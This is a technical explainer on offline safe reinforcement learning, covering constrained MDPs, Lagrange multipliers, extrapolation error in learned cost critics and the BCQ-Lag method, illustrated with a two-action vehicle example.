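# Offline safe reinforcement learning from fixed datasets: BCQ-Lag, C-CRR and COptiDICE

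## What is the problem of learning a safe policy from a fixed dataset?

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a decision rule from recorded experience alone and requires the rule's expected harm to stay under a set limit. It combines two older lines of work, offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, and safe reinforcement learning, which tracks a cost as well as the usual reward and caps that cost. The rule's safety therefore has to be judged without trying the rule out.

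Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error: a program acts, records what happened, improves its decision rule and acts again. Its early attempts are bad, and they happen in the real environment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on the field, points out that such trials are expensive in robotics and education and dangerous in driving and health care. It gives the example of medicine, where clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained program treat a patient and would not allow a partly trained one, but treatment histories of real patients already exist.

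### States, actions and critics

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. At each step an agent observes a *state* $s$ and takes an *action* $a$. It then receives a number, the *reward* $r$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. A *constrained* Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number per step, the *cost* $c$, and a limit on the policy's expected cumulative cost.

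The smallest example that shows every part of the problem has one state and two actions. A vehicle on an endless road can drive slow, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, or fast, which has a reward of 2 and an average cost of 1. The cost limit is 0.3 per step. The dataset is a log of earlier driving in which 80% of the steps are slow and 20% are fast. Half of the logged fast steps have a cost of 2 and the other half have a cost of 0. Every step leads back to the same state, so the vehicle's current action doesn't affect what it can do later. This removes most of the difficulty of real problems and makes the constraint easy to see.

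Most methods work with a *Q-function*. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action drawn from $\pi$ in that state. A *Bellman backup* takes the current guess at $Q$, computes the right-hand side with it and makes the result the new guess. Repeated exact backups converge to the true Q-function, as Levine and colleagues explain. In problems too large for a table, a neural network takes the place of $Q$ and trains on backups computed from sampled transitions. Such a network is a *critic*, and the policy beside it is the *actor*. Safe methods of this kind train two critics, $Q_R$ for reward and $Q_C$ for cost.

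Suppose the vehicle goes fast 30% of the time and $\gamma$ is 0.99. It earns 1.3 per step on average, for a discounted total of 130. Taking slow now and following the policy afterwards is worth $1 + 0.99 \times 130 = 129.7$, while taking fast now is worth 130.7. The policy's discounted cost is 30, which becomes 29.7 if the vehicle takes slow now and 30.7 if it takes fast. The action $a'$ in the backup comes from the policy under evaluation and might not appear in the log. The backup can therefore introduce extrapolation error, which is a critic's error on actions the data do not cover.

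### Totals and per-step averages

A limit of 0.3 per step and a discounted total of 30 are the same requirement in different units. The link between them is the *stationary distribution*, also known as the occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[P_0(s,a)+\gamma P_1(s,a)+\gamma^2 P_2(s,a)+\dots\big],$$

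where $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ sum to one, so $d^\pi$ is a probability distribution. The average reward under $d^\pi$ is $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted total, an identity derived in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 0.01, so a reward total of 130 becomes 1.3 per step and a cost total of 30 becomes 0.3. With a single state, $d^\pi$ is the policy's action probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. With many states, it also depends on how often the policy visits each state.

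Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, which introduced one of the three methods covered below, define the value of a policy as such an average, $V_R(\pi)$ for reward and $V_C(\pi)$ for cost. Other papers use other units, so a reader comparing cost limits across papers has to check the units. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, study simulated robot tasks with a budget of 25 for an episode of up to 1,000 steps. Their algorithms train critics on discounted targets, but the evaluation counts undiscounted totals. Spread over a full episode, that budget is 0.025 per step. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead multiplies the same budget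 by $1-\gamma$, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ would give 0.25 per step. This is ten times as large only because it treats 25 as a discounted total rather than an episode sum.

### The limit and the price of cost

With both values on one scale, the CMDP objective is short:

$$\max_\pi V_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_C(\pi)\le\hat c.$$

In the example, a policy is a single number $p$, the share of steps on which the vehicle goes fast. Reward per step is $1+p$ and cost per step is $p$. Both rise with $p$, so the best choice is the largest $p$ the limit permits, which is $0.3$ and gives a reward of 1.3 per step.

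| Policy | Share fast | Reward per step | Cost per step | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| As in the log | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Optimum | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Always fast | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The optimal policy here has to randomise. The only two deterministic policies are always slow, which gives up 0.3 of reward unnecessarily, and always fast, whose cost is more than three times the limit. Randomising is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), where at least one optimal policy is always deterministic. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, describe this as a basic difference between the two kinds of problem. However, little randomisation may be needed. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a constrained MDP with $M$ constraints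 has an optimal stationary policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. With one cost limit, a policy over thousands of states may therefore need to randomise in only one of them.

Few algorithms attack the constrained problem head-on. The usual move is a Lagrangian relaxation, which folds the constraint into the objective. In the form that Lee and colleagues give, it is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; V_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(V_C(\pi)-\hat c\big).$$

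The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost is penalized. Because values are linear in the per-step rewards and costs, the inner problem for any fixed $\lambda$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the single reward $R - \lambda C$, and any standard method can be applied to it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this convenience as one reason the expected-cost constraint is so popular.

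When the multiplier $\lambda$ is 0.5, a fast step in the example is worth $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ against 1 for slow, so the best response is always to go fast, which exceeds the limit. When $\lambda$ is 2, a fast step is worth nothing and the best response is always to go slow. The inner maximum is $2 - 0.7\lambda$ for $\lambda$ below 1, which falls as $\lambda$ grows, and $1 + 0.3\lambda$ above 1, which rises. Its lowest point is at $\lambda = 1$, where the value is 1.3, the same as the constrained optimum. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that these two values agree for problems that meet Slater's condition, which requires some policy strictly inside the limits (always going slow qualifies here). The optimal multiplier is also the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is relaxed, so raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the best reward by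 0.1.

Finding the correct multiplier is not enough to find the right policy. At $\lambda = 1$ both actions are worth 1, as the last column of the table shows, so every mixture of them solves the inner problem, including always fast. The critics from the earlier calculation also tie, with $Q_R - Q_C$ equal to 100 for either action. Something besides the multiplier therefore has to select the 30% mixture. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes this point to show that one can't simply learn the correct multiplier and then treat the problem as an ordinary one.

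In practice, an algorithm alternates between adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$ and the policy. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, gives the usual rule for updating $\lambda$, which is to add a small step size times the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, without letting $\lambda$ fall below zero. According to the same page, the outcome is sensitive to the starting value and the step size. Setting either too high can keep reward low, while setting either too low can leave the constraint unmet.

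The two-action example also shows that training can fail to settle on a single suitable policy. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the policy always takes the best action for the current $\lambda$. The vehicle goes fast and exceeds the limit by 0.7, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.07 per update until it passes 1 at the fifteenth. The policy then switches to always going slow, cost drops to zero, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.03 per update until the policy switches back. Averaged over many updates, the vehicle goes fast 30% of the time, as it should, but each individual policy goes either always fast or always slow. Lu and colleagues describe the same problem at full scale. The classical guarantees hold for a mixture of all the policies produced during training, but practitioners deploy only the last one, which can oscillate, because storing the rest takes too much memory.

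### The limit binds an average

$V_C(\pi)$ is an expectation, so a policy can satisfy the constraint, and count as safe by definition, even if many individual episodes exceed the cost limit. Under the optimal policy in the example, the total cost over 1,000 steps has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of about 23, and close to half of such episodes end above 300.

Costs can be far more lopsided than that. Tetteh and Fleming imagine a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. They then measured the worst tenth of episodes for five standard safe-learning algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. The average cost in that tail ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of those policies also exceeded the budget on average, but one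 algorithm had a mean cost of 19 on one task and a tail average of 139. All five algorithms learn by trial and error in the simulator, and each result comes from only one to four training runs, so the exact multiples are only a rough guide. Still, the results show that a policy can meet its budget on average and have some very high-cost episodes.

Stricter definitions exist. Wachi and colleagues list seven in common use, including a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, a total cost that must stay under the threshold with probability one, and a threshold that applies at every step. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires an expected cost of zero, which rules out any violation because costs are never negative. Under that rule the vehicle may only go slow, and the best reward is 1. BCQ-Lag, C-CRR and COptiDICE all constrain expected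 cost, so any compliance they achieve is only on average.

### What the log contains

The fixed dataset is a list of transitions, each recording a state, the action taken there, the reward, the cost and the next state. Lee and colleagues add an initial state to each record because the stationary distribution depends on where episodes begin. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds a flag to distinguish transitions that truly end an episode from those where the time limit ran out. The *behaviour policy* that produced the data is usually unknown and may be a mixture of several policies. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) assumes that the dataset contains both safe and unsafe trajectories. In addition to the cost limit, it requires the learned policy to differ from the behaviour policy by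 no more than a set amount.

The second constraint reflects the learner's inability to run its current policy and measure the cost. An online algorithm can do this and adjust $\lambda$ accordingly. An offline algorithm has to estimate the cost of any policy other than the logged one from the logged behaviour, a task known as *off-policy evaluation*, and adjust $\lambda$ using that estimate. In the vehicle example, copying the log would be safe, with a cost of 0.2 and a reward of 1.2. Gaining the last 0.1 of reward means going fast more often than the driver did, and the learner has to estimate the cost of that from the 20% of steps that show fast driving.

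The three methods differ in what they estimate from the log. OmniSafe's *Supported Algorithms* lists BCQ-Lag and C-CRR under "Q-Learning Based" and COptiDICE, which it spells COptDICE, under "DICE Based". The first two learn action values with Bellman backups and keep the policy near logged behaviour by different means. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the library, traces them to two methods with no cost limit, BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning, 2019) and CRR (critic regularized regression, 2020). *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced BCQ-Lag as a baseline for its own method by adding a Lagrangian penalty to BCQ. COptiDICE does not use action values. It solves for the stationary distribution of the best policy, expressed as a reweighting of the dataset. DICE stands for DIstribution Correction Estimation, and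 the corrections are those weights.

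## Why do policies learned from logged data break cost limits?

An offline algorithm accepts any policy whose estimated cost is under the limit, so it can accept a policy whose true cost is over the limit. This would sometimes happen even if underestimates and overestimates were equally common. Training makes it more likely, because selecting for high estimated reward and low estimated cost also selects for policies whose reward is overestimated or whose cost is underestimated.

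### How a missing action leads to a wrong policy

Suppose the vehicle from the example has a third setting, very fast, with a reward of 3 and a true average cost of 4. The logged driver never used it. Going fast adds half as much cost per unit of extra reward as going very fast, so the best policy under the limit is still to go fast 30% of the time.

Each of the cost critic's backups takes its next action from the policy in training. Once that policy gives the action "very fast" some probability, the critic's training targets start to include its own estimate for an action with no data. The network still outputs a value for that action, but no logged step corrects it. Suppose this value corresponds to a cost of 1.5 per step instead of the true 4, while the reward critic's estimate happens to be right.

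On these estimates, going very fast on 20% of steps and slow on the rest has a cost of 0.3 and a reward of 1.4, which is higher than the true optimum of 1.3. Its real cost is 0.8 per step, nearly three times the limit. The multiplier $\lambda$ can't fix this, because it depends on the estimated cost, which equals the limit.

An online algorithm would find the mistake by driving very fast and recording the cost. In online training, a policy tries the actions that its critic overrates, and the new data correct the critic. The error can even be useful, since it leads to exploration. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018), which introduced BCQ, contrasts this with training on a fixed dataset, where the error stays because the policy can't collect new data to correct it.

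The problem can occur even when the log contains only optimal behaviour. Fujimoto and colleagues construct a case with two states, A and B, and two actions, 0 and 1. The best policy takes action 1 in A, for a reward of 1, and then action 0 in B, which gives no reward but leads back to A. The log contains exactly those two steps. Their learner estimates an action's value by averaging over similar logged steps with the same action. Because the log has only one example of each action, the learner gives each action the same value in both states. At $\gamma = 0.99$ these values are 50.3 for action 1 and 49.7 for action 0, which are correct for the two logged state-action pairs. The learner therefore also takes action 1 in B, which gives no reward and is not in the log.

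### The experiments that exposed the error

Many researchers had assumed that off-policy algorithms could learn from data collected by any policy, because their backups do not depend on how the data were collected. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this assumption on a simulated one-legged hopping robot with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. They built three datasets of a million steps each and trained a separate DDPG agent on each, without letting it act.

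In one test, two agents trained side by side with the same algorithm on the same growing dataset. The active agent controlled the robot and collected the data, and the passive agent only learned from it. The passive agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the active agent's stayed stable. The agents started from different random policies, and only the active agent could test its own estimates.

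The second dataset came from an agent that acted with heavy random noise, to cover as many states and actions as possible. The new agent's value estimates were still highly unstable, and its performance suffered. The third dataset came from a trained expert. The new agent soon chose actions the expert never took, because it extrapolated higher values for them, and it failed to learn the task.

On two toy problems, a pendulum and a two-joint arm, DDPG learned successfully from only 5,000 steps of random actions. It succeeded because these problems are small enough for random actions to cover most of what a policy might do.

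Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could avoid the error by detecting which values were extrapolations. On the expert data, they trained groups of 4 or 10 critics and a policy that chose the actions on which the critics disagreed least. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ.

A follow-up, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), used Atari games and data from a single behaviour policy. Existing algorithms did worse than the behaviour policy, and the strongest performers had stable value estimates. Both papers measured only reward. A cost critic learns by the same backups from the same log, so it can make the same error, which can make a policy that breaks the cost limit appear to meet it.

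### How a small error becomes a large one

For problems small enough to store values in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues derive an exact formula for the error. Write $\epsilon(s,a)$ for the gap between the learned and the true value. Then

$$\epsilon(s,a) = b(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon(s',a')\big],$$

where $b(s,a)$ is the error that arises at this pair because the transitions in the log differ from the true ones. The second term brings in the error at the next state and action. This is the Bellman equation with errors in place of rewards, so errors accumulate over time just as rewards do.

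Take the simplest case, in which every bootstrapped value (the critic's own estimate inside a target) is off by the same amount $\delta$. The first backup contributes an error of $\gamma\delta$, the next $\gamma^2\delta$, and so on, for a total of

$$\gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \gamma^3\delta + \dots = \frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 99 times $\delta$, so a cost critic that is too low by 0.2 at each backup underestimates the discounted total by 19.8. A vehicle that goes fast on 49.8% of steps has a true discounted cost of 49.8 but an estimated cost of 30. The limit is also 30, so the algorithm accepts a policy whose true cost exceeds the limit by two thirds.

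An error of 0.2 is two thirds of the per-step limit, but it is hard to notice because it is only 0.4% of a critic value near 50. The error would be easier to see with a shorter horizon. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy's total cost would be about 5, and 0.2 would be 4% of it. The cost critic therefore needs very high relative accuracy when the horizon is long.

### Why cost is harder than reward

If the reward critic $Q_R$ overestimates every action by 20, the best action still ranks first, so an error shared by all actions does little harm. Lee and colleagues point out that reward estimates can be useful for improving a policy as long as they rank the actions correctly, but the cost constraint uses the estimated value directly.

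The multiplier is where the absolute value enters. With an accumulated error of −19.8, the correct policy of going fast 30% of the time has an estimated cost of 10.2. This is well under 30, so $\lambda$ falls and the policy speeds up until the estimate reaches the limit. An error in the other direction makes the policy too cautious:

| Error in each bootstrapped value | Error in the discounted total | Share fast when the estimate reaches 30 | True cost per step | Reward per step |
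|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −19.8 | 49.8% | 0.498 | 1.498 |
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| +0.2 | +19.8 | 10.2% | 0.102 | 1.102 |

Underestimating a policy's cost leads it to break the limit, while overestimating the cost sacrifices reward that could have been earned within the limit. The policy that breaks the limit also has the highest reward, so ranking policies by reward alone would put it first.

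Real estimation errors vary from action to action, and they don't cancel out because the policy update chooses actions based on the estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues describe how maximising over noisy reward estimates leads to persistent overestimation. A constrained method maximises $Q_R - \lambda Q_C$. Because cost is subtracted, the same step favours actions whose cost is underestimated.

Suppose ten unlogged actions have the same reward and a true cost of 1 each, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 0.23, which is under the limit of 0.3. The critic's estimates are unbiased across the ten actions, but its estimate for the selected action is far too low.

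Raising $\lambda$ can make this selection stronger. The objective multiplies any error in $Q_C$ by $\lambda$, so when $\lambda$ is large, an action with an underestimated cost gains a larger advantage over other actions. Lee and colleagues also note that the critic, the policy and the multiplier all depend on one another, and that adjusting $\lambda$ adds to the training instability that unlogged actions already cause.

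### Unfamiliar states and unsafe data

Keeping the policy to logged actions would have prevented the mistake with the very fast setting, but such a policy can still reach states that the log doesn't cover. Suppose the vehicle's brakes overheat after ten fast steps in a row. A driver who goes fast on a random 20% of steps would probably never take ten fast steps in a row in a million steps, while a policy that goes fast on 30% would do it about four times. The log would then contain every action the policy takes, but not the state with hot brakes or its cost.

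Safety measures during data collection can leave gaps in the data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when a supervisor stops a dangerous run early, the log contains the actions that led towards danger but not what would have followed. A policy that copies those actions continues into states with no data.

A milder form of the problem affects states that are in the log but rare. Training draws logged steps uniformly at random, so the critic fits best where the old driver went most often. Fujimoto and colleagues note that reweighting the steps to match the new policy helps only if the log contains the states and actions that occur under that policy. Small samples also add error. If a log has 20 fast steps and only 8 of them happen to be costly, fast driving appears to cost 0.8 instead of 1, and the limit appears to allow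 37.5% of steps to be fast.

A learned policy can also break the limit when the critic is accurate but the logged behaviour is unsafe. Suppose the driver went fast 60% of the time. Copying the log costs 0.6 per step, twice the limit. A method that keeps the share of fast steps within ten percentage points of the log can't get the cost below 0.5, whatever the value of $\lambda$. On randomly generated test problems, Lee and colleagues found that all their baseline methods severely violated the limit when the policy that collected the data broke it.

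Whether a method allows the safe policy depends on how it measures closeness to the data. The safe policy, which goes fast on 30% of steps, uses only logged actions, because the driver went slow on 40% of steps. A rule that forbids unlogged actions therefore allows it, while a rule that keeps the action frequencies close to the log does not. The reward signal can add to the problem. Liu and colleagues describe trajectories with high reward and high cost as a risky temptation for offline learners, and their benchmark includes a filter that removes trajectories with high reward and low cost to imitate poorly collected data.

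### When staying close to the data makes a policy safe

Staying close to the data can also keep a policy safe. Li and colleagues trained offline algorithms with no cost signal and deliberately wrong rewards: zero for every step, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign reversed. In a medium-quality dataset for the hopping robot, an average episode lasted 457 steps before the robot fell. Policies trained on this dataset with ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic) kept the robot up for an average of more than 997 out of a possible 1,000 steps under each wrong reward, compared with 808 under the true reward.

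The explanation is pessimism, the practice of giving low values to actions that might lead outside the data. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves an implicit constrained problem, in which the cost is 1 for any state-action pair absent from the data and 0 for any other, and the limit is zero. They call the resulting tendency to stay within the data over the long run a "survival instinct". In the robot datasets, episodes end when the robot falls. The researchers removed these falls before training on wrong rewards, so the only way to stay within the remaining data for long is to keep hopping. Removing the falls does not by itself explain the result, since ATAC with the true reward and the same removal still lasted only 840 steps.

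The safety guarantee has conditions. The algorithm must be pessimistic enough, the data must cover only safe states, and some safe policy must be able to stay within them. Good reward under wrong labels needs more, namely that policies that stay within the data also perform well. Li and colleagues report clear failures where these conditions are weak:

- A simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, has episodes of equal length whether it runs well or badly. Wrong rewards there mostly gave results no better than imitation.
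- Datasets from many different policies offer many ways to stay within the data, some of them poor, so the true reward mattered more.
- CQL (conservative Q-learning), a popular offline algorithm, kept a simulated walking robot up for only 105 steps with zero reward, on a dataset whose episodes averaged 840.

They also tested the idea on 16 datasets from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which mix safe and unsafe behaviour. They deleted every step with a non-zero cost and trained two pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, without imposing a cost limit. By the normalised costs they report, ATAC met the limit on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6. On the four tasks that involve driving in a circle, both had costs between 2.4 and 6 times the limit. These figures come from three training runs per setting, and the researchers chose each algorithm's degree of pessimism by testing the trained policies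 in the simulator, which a true offline user could not do.

Deleting costly steps can also raise the learned policy's cost when costs are random, as they are for the vehicle's fast steps. The half of the fast steps that had zero cost stay in the log, so an ordinary learner would always go fast, at a true average cost of 1 per step. Because the vehicle has only one state, filtering by state can't separate its safe steps from its unsafe ones.

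The survival instinct therefore helps when the data collectors kept unsafe behaviour out of the log, or when a filter can remove it without hiding the danger. If most of the logged behaviour is unsafe, the same pull towards the data keeps the policy breaking the cost limit. Li and colleagues similarly warn that even correct reward labels may not produce the right behaviour if the data is biased against what the user wants.

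## How does BCQ-Lag work?

BCQ-Lag restricts a policy to actions that resemble the logged ones and penalizes it for their estimated cost. The restriction comes from BCQ, which Fujimoto and colleagues built to avoid extrapolation error. The penalty is weighted by a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ that changes during training. Haoran Xu, Xianyuan Zhan and Xiangyu Zhu combined the two in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their main text describes the combination in one sentence, which leaves out several details that affect whether the policy meets the cost limit.

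### How BCQ chooses an action

In a small problem, an algorithm can look up which actions the log contains in each state. When states and actions are continuous, the log rarely contains the same state twice, so BCQ needs a model of which actions are typical. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a logged state and action into the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a short random code $z$. The decoder takes the state and a code and outputs an action $\tilde a$ that should match the logged action $a$. Training minimises

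$$(a-\tilde a)^2 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big).$$

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. After training, BCQ draws a code from that distribution and decodes it to get an action like those in the log. For the vehicle, a well-trained decoder outputs the slow action about 80% of the time and the fast action about 20%.

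BCQ draws $n$ candidates $a_1,\dots,a_n$ in this way. A small perturbation network $\xi$ then shifts each candidate by at most $\Phi$ in either direction, and it trains to make the shifted action's value as high as possible. Fujimoto and colleagues added this network so that the policy could reach good actions near the candidates without drawing a prohibitive number of them. Finally, a critic scores the shifted candidates and the policy takes the best one:

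$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a_i+\xi(s,a_i)} Q\big(s,\,a_i+\xi(s,a_i)\big).$$

BCQ trains two critics on the same target. With $a_i$ now standing for the shifted candidates in the next state, the target is

$$y = r+\gamma\max_i\Big[w\min_{j=1,2}Q'_j(s',a_i)+(1-w)\max_{j=1,2}Q'_j(s',a_i)\Big],$$

where $Q'_1$ and $Q'_2$ are slowly updated copies of the critics. (The original paper writes $\lambda$ for the weight $w$, which has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier.) The two critics tend to disagree where data are scarce. A weight near 1 makes the target rely on the lower estimate, which steers the policy away from actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

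The settings $n$ and $\Phi$ determine how far the policy can move from the log. BCQ imitates the behaviour policy when there is one candidate and no perturbation, and approaches ordinary Q-learning, including its extrapolation error, when there are very many candidates and the perturbation spans the whole action range. The defaults on the *bcq* documentation page of Tianshou, an open-source reinforcement learning library, are ten candidates and a weight of 0.75.

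Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for small deterministic problems, a tabular version of BCQ does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any logged state, provided the log also contains an action for every next state. On simulated robots, the neural version was the only algorithm in their comparison that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task. One task used 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions.

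This guarantee applies to the combined reward $r-\lambda c$ for a fixed $\lambda$. A policy can increase this combined reward by earning more reward at a higher cost, as always going fast does when $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the policy meets a cost limit.

### Adding a price for cost

The most direct way to add the constraint is to train a cost critic $Q_C$ beside the reward critics and to score each candidate by

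$$Q_R(s,a_i)-\lambda Q_C(s,a_i).$$

The perturbation network can train on the same score. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Algorithms* gives the equivalent loss for an online method, DDPG-Lag, as $-Q_R+\lambda Q_C$, where $Q_R$ is the lower of two reward estimates and $Q_C$ comes from one cost critic.

The multiplier then follows the plain gradient rule,

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+K_I(\hat C_k-\hat c)\big),$$

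where $\hat C_k$ is the current policy's estimated cost, $\hat c$ is the cost limit and $K_I$ is the step size.

In the vehicle example, fast has one more unit of immediate reward and one more unit of cost than slow, and everything after the current step is the same. Fast's score minus slow's is therefore $1-\lambda$. With ten candidates and $\lambda$ below 1, the policy goes fast whenever at least one candidate is fast, which has probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. With $\lambda$ above 1, it goes fast only if all ten candidates are fast, which happens about once in ten million steps.

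| Candidates | Share fast when λ is below 1 | Share fast when λ is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.00001% |

The optimum of 30% doesn't appear in the table. Setting $\lambda$ to exactly 1 doesn't produce it either, because all the candidates then tie, and choosing one at random reproduces the logged behavior. The best of these policies within the limit is plain imitation, with a reward of 1.2.

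$\lambda$ therefore keeps oscillating around 1 even with an exact cost estimate, as it does without the restriction to candidates. Each saved policy has a cost per step of either 0.89 or almost zero.

A learned cost critic widens the swings because its estimate lags behind the policy. At $\gamma=0.99$, each full backup closes only 1% of the gap between the old estimate and the new policy's true cost. If the policy switches from always slow to 89% fast, the estimate takes about 41 backups to rise from zero past the limit, while $\lambda$ keeps falling. After the reverse switch, the estimate takes about 109 backups to fall below the limit, while $\lambda$ keeps rising.

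### Details that affect whether the limit holds

Two implementations of BCQ-Lag that fit the description above can behave differently depending on where they use $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ affected only the perturbation network and the policy still took the candidate with the highest $Q_R$, the vehicle would go fast 89% of the time at any value of $\lambda$. Similarly, if the reward backup uses the candidate with the highest reward estimate, $Q_R$ predicts the future reward of a policy that ignores cost, which is more than the actual policy earns.

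The cost critic should back up through the action the policy would take, which is the candidate with the best combined score. BCQ's reward target takes a maximum over candidates, so copying it unchanged would make the cost critic back up through the candidate with the highest estimated cost. In the vehicle example, the estimated cost would then stay near 89 in discounted units even for a policy that always goes slow, and $\lambda$ would never stop rising.

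Putting more weight $w$ on the lower of two estimates is cautious for reward, but it risks underestimating cost. Suppose two critics estimate the average cost of a fast step at 0.8 and 1.2, when the true value is 1. A weight of 0.75 on the lower estimate gives 0.9, which would appear to allow 33% of steps to be fast. The same weight on the higher estimate gives 1.1, which would allow 27%. For this reason, Xu and colleagues use the lower of two reward critics in their own method but train only one cost critic.

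The multiplier update also needs the current policy's cost. The base class for Lagrangian algorithms in OmniSafe (2023) uses the mean episode cost from the library's training log. That works online, where the program runs the policy during training, but BCQ-Lag has to use an estimate from $Q_C$ instead.

Xu and colleagues write the constraint for such a combination as an average of $Q_C$ over states drawn from the log, with actions drawn from the current policy. This average can differ from the expected cost from the start of an episode. Suppose half of a log comes from motorway driving, where the discounted cost still to come is 10, and half from town driving, where it is 50. The average is 30, which meets a limit of 30, but if every episode starts in town, the policy's expected cost is 50.

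The limit must also be in the same units as the critic's estimates. OmniSafe's *Offline Algorithms* benchmark page tests BCQ-Lag with a cost limit of 25, which in this kind of benchmark is the total for an episode. With 1,000-step episodes and $\gamma=0.99$, a program that compared $Q_C$ directly with 25 would not start raising $\lambda$ until the policy's cost reached about 250 per episode.

### Damping the swings

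Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat $\lambda$ as the output of a controller. The plain update is what engineers call integral control, because $\lambda$ depends on the accumulated excess over the limit. It therefore responds late to a violation and stays high after the violation ends. They replace it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule:

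$$\Delta_k=\hat C_k-\hat c,\qquad I_k=\max(0,\,I_{k-1}+\Delta_k),\qquad D_k=\max(0,\,\hat C_k-\hat C_{k-1}),$$

$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D D_k\big).$$

The proportional term $K_P\Delta_k$ responds immediately to the current excess. The derivative term $K_D D_k$ raises $\lambda$ while cost is rising, even if cost is still below the limit, and does nothing when cost falls. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero reduces the update to the plain rule. Stooke and colleagues also divide the policy's objective by $1+\lambda$, so that a large $\lambda$ doesn't cause very large changes to the policy.

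They tested the rule on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot navigation tasks, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an online algorithm. With the plain rule, cost overshot the limit or oscillated in most environments. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, adding a proportional term damped the oscillations at each of four cost limits and kept the reward high. Raising the step size $K_I$ also removed the oscillations, but $\lambda$ then jumped between extremes and the policy received less reward.

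PID control can't produce the 30% policy in the vehicle example, because the learned policy depends only on whether $\lambda$ is above or below 1. A proportional term would mostly make the fast and slow policies alternate more often. PID control can damp this alternation only if the policy's cost changes gradually with $\lambda$.

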